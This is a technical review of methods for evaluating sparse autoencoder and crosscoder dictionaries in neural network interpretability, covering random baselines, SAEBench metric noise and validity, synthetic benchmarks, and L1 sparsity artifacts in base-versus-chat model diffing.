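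Other measures do separate trained from random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high interpretability scores on their random GPT-2, but few of its latents were stable across seeds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Its detection scores were 0.60 to 0.68 on three random networks and 0.76 to 0.84 on their trained versions. The paper attributes the random networks' scores above 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random weights, which fits the explanation for "papers".

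On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues compared their usual SAEs, which had 64 latents per activation dimension, with SAEs that had only two per dimension and k = 4. The small SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores, which is a more worrying result for choosing settings. The scores did fall sharply in later layers when SAEs had been trained on only a million tokens, so they could detect extreme undertraining.

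### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
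- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The baselines and fully trained SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test, RAVEL, might involve changing which country the model says Paris is in without changing which language it says is spoken there.

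No single baseline achieved all three scores. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one, which also matched the trained SAE on interpretability. Across all layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for most comparisons, although many of the gaps are small. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

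Editing scores should be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, which is what an edit that did nothing would score, because the score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. In one Llama experiment, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527. On Gemma's layer 12, the frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.554, which is much closer to the baseline than to the trained SAE's 0.720.

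The interpretability score depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn, so their scores are weaker evidence about random directions than they might seem. The frozen encoder does test random firing patterns, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so the score distinguishes learned firing from random firing. But it barely distinguishes a normal decoder from one whose directions have to stay near their random starting points. The gap of 0.02 to 0.03 is about as large as the gain that Ghosh and colleagues got on another version of the score by selecting more varied training data.

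The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This has a similarity of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a randomly placed feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. The starting directions are therefore almost certainly not good matches for the feature, but the latents can still move part of the way towards it.

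They also tried stricter limits. The table adds the most similarity that a latent could reach with a perpendicular feature under each limit.

| Required similarity to the start | Possible similarity to the feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
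| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and editing scores drop little as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95. But moving from a frozen decoder to a limit of 0.95 closes about three-quarters of the editing gap with the trained SAE, so small learned changes in direction seem to matter a lot for editing. In probing, however, the frozen decoder beats all three soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain the high probing scores by noting that, among 73,728 latents, some will track a labelled concept by chance.

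The frozen row in this table differs from the one in the earlier table because its directions are spread evenly through the space. For their main results, the researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions to follow the overall spread of real activations, so that random baseline contains information about the network. Matching the spread raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

The soft-frozen baseline is based on observations of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most decoder columns still pointed close to their random starting directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar result for SAEs trained with little compute. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoders from different seeds were barely more similar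 than random dictionaries. Stopping training when reconstruction levels off could therefore produce directions that mostly reflect the seed.

### The synthetic test

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Each sample contained about 20 features. The SAEs had the correct width and L0. In the harder version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others.

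| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.71 | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |

TopK recovered about five times as many features, a difference that explained variance did not reflect. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. TopK had no such advantage over its random baselines on Gemma.

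The SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, but these were almost all among the most common. Given how the researchers drew the frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants to explain typical activations, but missing the rest could be a serious problem for someone looking for a rare feature, such as one linked to a dangerous behaviour.

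A design's results may also depend on how the researchers trained it. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true directions worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that they did best. Explained variance ranked the four designs in the right order in the new results at k = 20, but not in the earlier study.

Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes evaluation methods, not SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the gaps on each metric separately. Training the baselines would roughly quadruple the GPU time, which was about 12 hours on one GPU for each of their SAEs.

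### Interpretability and steering

An interpretability score could still be useful if it predicted how well a dictionary works for some task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this for steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six values of L0, all with about 16,000 latents. They steered with 100 latents from each SAE, and a language-model judge rated whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

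They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance across the 90 SAEs was 0.298. This means that in a randomly chosen pair, the more interpretable SAE would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

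The correlation was weaker for the choice many practitioners face, which is between designs at a fixed L0:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. Each group has 15 SAEs and mixes the three language models, so the individual figures are rough. But the correlation is weak on both sides of 200, which is roughly the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for one of the layers in this study.

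Part of the reason may be that the two scores test different parts of an SAE. Interpretability depends on when the encoder makes a latent fire, while steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activations. Wang and colleagues also chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering scores by an average of 53% over the best existing selection method. Among these latents, steering scores had about zero correlation with interpretability. For steering, it therefore seems better to test how individual latents affect the output than to look for the most interpretable dictionary.

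### Image models with labelled concepts

Images often come with labels for what they show, so researchers can check latents without relying on written descriptions. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used organ labels to choose among 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, using about 910,000 CT and MRI images. They scored each latent by

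monosemanticity = coherence × specificity

Coherence measures how much the ten images that most activate a latent share the same organs. Specificity measures how concentrated those images are on a few organs. Each SAE was ranked by the average over its ten best latents. This ranking was then combined with another based on how well a few latents could replace the full representation in classification tasks.

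The monosemanticity and classification rankings often differed. For BiomedParse, the most monosemantic SAE ranked 12th on classification, and the team chose an SAE that ranked second on one criterion and third on the other. For DINOv3, they chose the most monosemantic SAE, which ranked 11th on classification. Weighting the two criteria differently could have led to other choices.

They also ran all 32 combinations on a BiomedParse model with random weights:

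| Network | Explained variance | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse, trained | 0.890–0.941 | 0.036–0.394 |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.038–0.202 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.649–0.841 | 0.356–0.714 |

Explained variance would rank some SAEs for the random network above every SAE for DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores separate DINOv3 from the random network completely, but they overlap for the trained and random versions of BiomedParse, so a badly chosen SAE on the trained model can score lower than a well-chosen one on the random model. Classification accuracy separated trained from random models more clearly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the SAEs for the random network reached at most 0.651, while the best one on trained BiomedParse reached about 0.82.

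Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether common scores differ between trained SAEs and an untrained one. One score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a latent, hardly changed. This may be another case of a random baseline keeping real structure, since an image model already gives similar images similar activations, and even a random direction can pick out a group of them. Klotz and colleagues also note that such scores were designed for single latents, not whole SAEs. Averaging them across a dictionary therefore needs its own justification.

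They propose two measures that did separate the SAEs. One finds up to three latents that together fire on images with a labelled concept and calculates an F1 score. Larger untrained SAEs also do better on this by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The other measure uses pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose breast changes from plain to spotted:

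score = change in how often the "spotted" latents fire − change in how often the "plain" latents fire

If the "spotted" latents rise from firing on 20% of images to 70%, and the "plain" latents fall from 60% to 30%, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. An untrained SAE scored close to zero.

Klotz and colleagues tested their measures on entirely untrained SAEs, which have learned neither their directions nor their firing patterns. They didn't try the measures on partly frozen SAEs like those Korznikov and colleagues used, which are harder to distinguish from normal ones.

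The best width also depended on the measure. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but the score for edited images peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths as a compromise. Both measures need labelled concepts, so they can't show which dictionary best finds features nobody has thought to label.

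## SAEBench as a guide to choosing a dictionary

Labelled concepts make a better test when there is good reason to think the network uses them. For example, a network that plays legal chess moves has to keep track of the pieces, so a good dictionary should have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Researchers therefore know some of what the network represents, though not all of it.

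### Board games and a known task in GPT-2

In 2024, Adam Karvonen and other researchers compared the SAE latents of networks trained on chess and Othello with the contents of each square and with simple strategic patterns. These scores are computed from a game board, so researchers can't use them on a language model.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that other researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small, so that the concepts would be ones the model actually uses. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary". The earlier work found that the model relies on which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first.

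Makelov and colleagues used these three facts to build a dictionary by hand. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is

u(Mary) = (average activation when the answer is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences)

They calculated the other directions in the same way. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtracted u(Mary) from the activation and added u(Anna). They counted the edit as correct if the model then predicted the same word as it did with activations from a real sentence about Anna. For an SAE, they made the same change by removing one latent and adding another.

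Ordinary L1 SAEs trained on these sentences reconstructed the activations well enough for GPT-2 to do the task, but edits with their latents were much less accurate than edits with the handmade dictionary. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to the handmade dictionary's accuracy. Good reconstruction therefore did not show that a dictionary could be used to change one fact at a time.

An edit can also succeed by replacing more than it was meant to. With about 100,000 latents, an SAE could have one for every combination of names and word order, and swapping that one latent would replace all of the model's information about the sentence. To catch this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

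Their method requires someone to first work out which facts the model uses. So far, this is practical mainly for sentences that follow a template. SAEBench covers many more concepts, but there is less evidence that the model represents them in the form being tested.

### The tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. The SAEs covered seven designs, three widths and L0s from 20 to about 1,000, and all were trained on the same data in the same order. Four of the metrics are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and absorption. The other four measure the effects of changing some latents.

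RAVEL tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others. For example, it copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan. Training on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how well unrelated facts are preserved. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87.

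The unlearning test sets latents linked to hazardous biology to negative values whenever they fire. It then checks whether the model gets biology questions wrong but still correctly answers questions on subjects such as history and geography.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue. Karvonen and colleagues train it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it can rely on gender. They then set the N latents most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

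SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.74 and the best is 0.95, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. It zeroes the N latents that matter most to one of the classifiers and compares the damage:

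TPP = (drop in accuracy for the target class) − (average drop for the other classes)

If accuracy falls by 0.15 for accountants and by an average of 0.03 for the other classes, the score for accountants is 0.12. The published score is the average of these scores over the classes.

Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing because it is a demanding test. Strengthening a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others, but zeroing removes the concept completely only if it covers every latent that carries it.

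### Better reconstruction without better task scores

The SAEs with the best reconstruction were often not the best at these tasks. At L0s between 40 and 200 on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs generally led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed better. Standard L1 SAEs had the worst loss recovered of all seven designs, but with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they were the best at probing with a single latent.

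The best width and L0 also depended on the metric:

| Metric | Effect of a wider dictionary | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often low |
| Absorption | Worse for most designs | High |
| Sparse probing | Little clear difference | Often moderate |
| SCR | Worse for most designs | Often moderate |
| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Above 400 |

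Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. *Sparse but Wrong* recommends about 200 for the same layer, but its goal is to match the number of features present on an average token, and a value that does reasonably well on several tasks needn't do that. Karvonen and colleagues also decline to combine the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary, so a practitioner still has to decide which task matters.

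The results also depended on the language model. Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly. If so, the test works poorly on small models, and the result is little help in choosing a dictionary for them.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, so even a highly ranked SAE may not be the best tool for the job.

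### How large a difference has to be

SAEBench's metrics are meant to give the same result when rerun. Fixing the random seed achieves this, but it also repeats the same random error in every run. In May 2026, Chanin measured this error by evaluating one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different seeds, so any difference between the scores came from the evaluation.

Suppose someone evaluates two equally good SAEs once each, and the scores have a standard deviation of s. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, a 95% test uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

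smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For automated interpretability, s is 0.004, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016. For TPP with 50 latents, s is 0.021, and the threshold is 0.083.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
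| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On TPP, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single comparison to be informative. The 113-dataset probing test that SAEBench added after publication is much less noisy than the original five-dataset test.

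RAVEL's noise is low only in the average of its two halves. The halves have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it is actually 0.001. A run that changes the intended fact more often must therefore tend to disturb other facts more, and a comparison based on only one half could be badly misleading.

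Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. With S evaluations of each SAE, the threshold becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t is the 95% multiplier for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3s for three evaluations and 1.5s for five. Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from his formula. Five evaluations would lower the TPP threshold from 0.083 to about 0.031. The noise varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for other dictionaries.

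### The best of many noisy scores

The threshold applies to two SAEs that someone picked before seeing any scores. But when a practitioner evaluates many SAEs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score probably reflects chance as well as the quality of the latents.

Consider a grid of eighteen dictionaries, from three widths and six sparsity levels, and suppose that all eighteen are equally good. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of eighteen scores is on average 1.82 standard deviations above the true value. For TPP with 50 latents, the expected winning score is

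0.094 + 1.82 × 0.021 ≈ 0.132

The winner looks 41% better than it is, and its expected score would fall back to 0.094 in a second evaluation with a new seed. The best and worst of the eighteen would differ by 3.64 standard deviations on average, close to the 3.93 threshold. With automated interpretability, the same selection would add only about 0.007 to the winner's score.

Real dictionaries differ in quality, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Choosing an SAE with one set of scores and reporting another gives a fair score for the chosen SAE. Claiming that its design is better also requires training new SAEs, because the chosen one may have come from a lucky training run.

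SAEBench's unlearning test includes a selection of this kind. It tries sixteen combinations of settings on each SAE, discards those that damage other knowledge too much, and reports the score of the one that removes the most biology knowledge. Every SAE gets the same sixteen attempts, so the selection doesn't necessarily favour any of them, but the reported score probably overstates how well the edit would work on new questions.

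### Telling similar dictionaries apart

To see whether the metrics could detect small differences between designs, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE. They differed only in how many nested sizes each training step sampled, from one to four. He trained each version with three seeds and evaluated nine checkpoints from each run, which gave 108 scores per metric. He then split the variance of each metric into three parts:

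share due to version = V(version) / (V(version) + V(seed) + V(checkpoint))

V(version) is the variance between the averages of the four versions, V(seed) is the variance between training seeds within a version, and V(checkpoint) is the variance within a single run. In simulations of pure noise, the share of variance due to version exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin counted any share above 20% as reliable.

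| Metric | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that are alive | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |

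Only seven of the 34 metrics passed. Three of the seven (squared error, explained variance, and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions) measure almost the same thing. The other four were the share of live latents, RAVEL, and two settings of the 113-dataset probing test.

Even these metrics didn't all favour the same version. Explained variance was highest with one nested size in every seed, but probing with five latents on the 113 datasets was best with two. Someone who relied on the metric with the clearest signal would have chosen by reconstruction, the criterion SAEBench was supposed to improve on.

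A low share doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because the four versions may be about equally good at what it measures. Nobody can check this on a real language model. Either way, one training run per version gives a practitioner little reason to prefer any of them. Each seed produced a different winner on nine of the 34 metrics, fewer than the roughly thirteen (38%) expected if all the winners were random.

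Chanin also checked whether different metrics ranked SAEs in the same order. For two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs with different values of k, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, it was 0.08, which is almost no agreement. The rankings from probing with one latent and probing with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only four SAEs, but the averages suggest that SAEBench can help with choosing between quite different designs and is much less useful for tuning a single design.

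### Checking the metrics against known features

A metric could have little noise and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested three of the metrics on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data with 16,384 known features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of those features into 128 trees. Each tree has one general feature at the top, and every feature above the bottom level has four more specific children. A child can appear only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never appear together. There are also weak correlations across the whole set, including the features outside the trees. The most common feature has a base probability of 40%, and the rarest 0.05%.

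Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs and seven L0s, and built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP from the known features. He then calculated the rank correlation between each metric and each of the two recovery scores. A useful metric should correlate clearly and positively with at least one of them.

| Metric | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct firing |
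|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

The probing rows cover single features that the SAE was wide enough to learn. Probing is a fairly good guide to whether directions are right but a weaker guide to whether latents fire at the right times, partly because the probe sets its own threshold for each latent and can ignore weak false alarms. Probing scores also saturate. With sixteen latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

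### Why SCR and TPP fail

SCR with N = 10 has a serious flaw, although it looks about as good as probing in the table. Chanin also evaluated a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions and firing at exactly the right times, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs got a higher SCR score than the perfect one.

A likely reason is that the test zeroes a fixed number of latents. The misleading cue in these synthetic tests is either one feature or a choice of two, so a perfect dictionary represents it with one or two latents. If the test zeroes ten, the other eight or nine can't remove any more of the cue, and zeroing them may destroy information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents scores better when all ten are zeroed. With N = 500, nearly all the removals from a clean dictionary are unnecessary, which would explain why better SAEs scored lower.

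SCR is also sensitive to the classifier's training settings. Raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with correct directions from 0.79 to 0.54 in a test that included some deliberately damaged SAEs. On three altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this strong evidence that SCR is unreliable. But each of those figures comes from only five trained SAEs, and correlations between unrelated rankings of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5.

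SCR is also unreliable when a classifier doesn't learn the misleading cue. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) leaves SCR out of its final results for image models because three of them barely seemed to use the background to tell waterbirds from land birds. When there is little bias to remove, the denominator of SCR is close to zero, so small errors in accuracy produce large changes in the score.

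TPP has a simpler problem at small N, where its scores are close to zero. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.025 at N = 10, with a standard deviation of 0.010. On the synthetic data, TPP at N = 10 was unrelated to whether directions were correct, and SAEs whose latents fired at the right times tended to score worse. At N = 100, TPP correlated more strongly with correct directions when the test used features too rare for the SAE to have learned (0.75) than when it used features the SAE could represent (0.46). Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how latents mix features. Both metrics can also fall as an SAE trains.

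SCR and TPP were meant to measure similar properties, but they can favour different SAEs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a TopK SAE did well on SCR, while one of the paper's new designs did better on TPP. The paper suggests that zeroing latents may favour TopK, because a zero in a TopK SAE clearly means that a concept is absent.

SCR is still somewhat informative about other proxy metrics. Across 246 SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.46 between SCR and a combined ranking on language-model loss and automated interpretability. This is weaker than showing that SCR is informative about the true features.

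Chanin recommends dropping both metrics, but this has a drawback. He took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder columns, so every latent fired as before but had another latent's direction.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, a few datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
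| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Probing and automated interpretability don't use the decoder, so they missed the damage completely. This means the most reliable probing test can't help in choosing a dictionary for steering. SCR, TPP and RAVEL all detected the damage. RAVEL is the best of the remaining options, but SAEBench's version has data only for Gemma 2 2B. On other language models, SAEBench can still test the decoder through reconstruction, absorption and unlearning, but Chanin didn't audit absorption or unlearning. The absorption test measures one specific failure, and the unlearning test works only on models that already answer the biology questions well.

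### Whether synthetic rankings transfer

SynthSAEBench could avoid these problems if the designs that recover its features best also work best on language models. Matryoshka SAEs recover the features of the synthetic data best, while matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct the data best.

A matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It finds the dictionary direction dᵢ that best matches the activation, subtracts that part, and repeats the process on the remainder r:

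r → r − (dᵢ · r)dᵢ

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes their directions overlap more. Explained variance rose for matching pursuit and fell for every other design, even though matching pursuit got worse at recovering the features. When directions overlap more, the remainder after each subtraction is likely to lie near some direction in the dictionary, whether or not the corresponding feature is present.

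The case for transfer is that the synthetic data reproduces several patterns from language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- Simple classifiers trained on labels detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
- A higher L0 makes latents miss fewer examples but raises more false alarms.
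- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

This is reasonable evidence about broad differences between designs, but some of it is circular. Matryoshka's success on language models includes its scores on SCR and TPP, metrics that Chanin rejected partly because they did badly on SynthSAEBench. We can't use the synthetic data to reject these metrics and also use them as evidence that the synthetic data is realistic. Without them, the evidence for Matryoshka on language models comes mainly from absorption, RAVEL and probing.

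The synthetic data may also suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. The top three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features, the same numbers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for the first three nested sizes. Matryoshka still led when they made the trees deeper and gave each feature two children instead of four, so its advantage doesn't depend on an exact match. But the variations they report all kept some hierarchy. If a language model's features are less hierarchical, Matryoshka's lead could shrink or disappear.

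Rankings can change even within synthetic data. Standard L1 SAEs recovered the directions best when the strength of each feature varied widely between samples. Training details matter too, since Matryoshka SAEs recovered the directions worst when Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, or how correlated and hierarchical they are. They recommend using synthetic data to test ideas quickly, then checking the promising ones on language models.

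That check can't measure recovery directly, so researchers have to validate their interpretation of each latent, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes.

Some researchers now report the less noisy probing test alongside the original. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues, for example, gave results on both the default datasets and the set of 113 datasets, using between 1 and 32 latents. More datasets make it easier to tell dictionaries apart, but several candidates will often still be within the margin of error. A researcher who wants to make a claim about the language model can repeat the analysis with each of those candidates instead of treating the highest-scoring one as correct.

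## How the sparsity penalty changed what crosscoders said about chat training

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version to find out what chat training had changed. Both dictionaries had about 100 active latents per token. The one trained with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed to belong to the chat model alone, while the one trained with BatchTopK had 134.

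### One dictionary for two models

Both dictionaries were crosscoders, a design from Anthropic that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, applied to a similar question. A crosscoder reads the activations of two models on the same token and reconstructs both. Each latent has a single activation, z, but a separate decoder direction for each model:

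base reconstruction = Σ zⱼ dⱼ(base) + offset

chat reconstruction = Σ zⱼ dⱼ(chat) + offset

Unlike the columns of an ordinary SAE, these directions can have any length, and the L1 penalty includes the lengths:

loss = squared error in base + squared error in chat + λ Σ zⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The relative norm difference compares the two lengths:

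Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

Δ is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0.5 when the two directions are equally long, and 0 when the chat direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Base-only latents have a Δ of at most 0.1, and shared latents have a Δ between 0.4 and 0.6.

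Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors for the two models, the latents fell into three obvious groups. One group was shared, and the other two each contained between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to one model. They took the model-specific latents to indicate features learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, the training that turned the base model into Claude. They called the results very preliminary and said that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

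Their reading assumes that if a latent has no base direction, the base model doesn't represent the corresponding feature. Minder and colleagues found two reasons why this assumption can be false under an L1 penalty.

### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty shortens both directions, and it can remove the shorter one altogether. Suppose both models represent a feature in the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. For each model, training chooses a reconstructed strength s that minimizes

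(true strength − s)² + λs

The best s is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative.

| λ | Strength in the chat reconstruction | Strength in the base reconstruction | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The models are the same in every row, but at λ = 0.8 the latent becomes "chat-only". Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The feature is still in the base model's activations, but it ends up in the reconstruction error.

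### Latent decoupling

In the other case, latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the feature in the base model, but with different latents. Suppose a feature has the same direction and strength 1 in both models. Out of 100 tokens, both models represent it on 60, only the chat model on 20, and only the base model on the other 20. Two dictionaries can reconstruct this equally well:

| Dictionary | Latents | L1 penalty, divided by λ | Active latents, summed over tokens |
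|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for "both models", one for "chat only", one for "base only" | 3 | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 100 |
| One latent for the chat model, one for the base model | 2 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 160 |

Both dictionaries have the same L1 penalty, because the penalty on a shared latent already counts its base and chat directions and splitting the latent in two adds nothing. The smaller dictionary also leaves a latent free for something else. But its chat latent has no base direction, so it counts as chat-only even though the base model represents the same feature on 60 of the 80 tokens where the latent fires.

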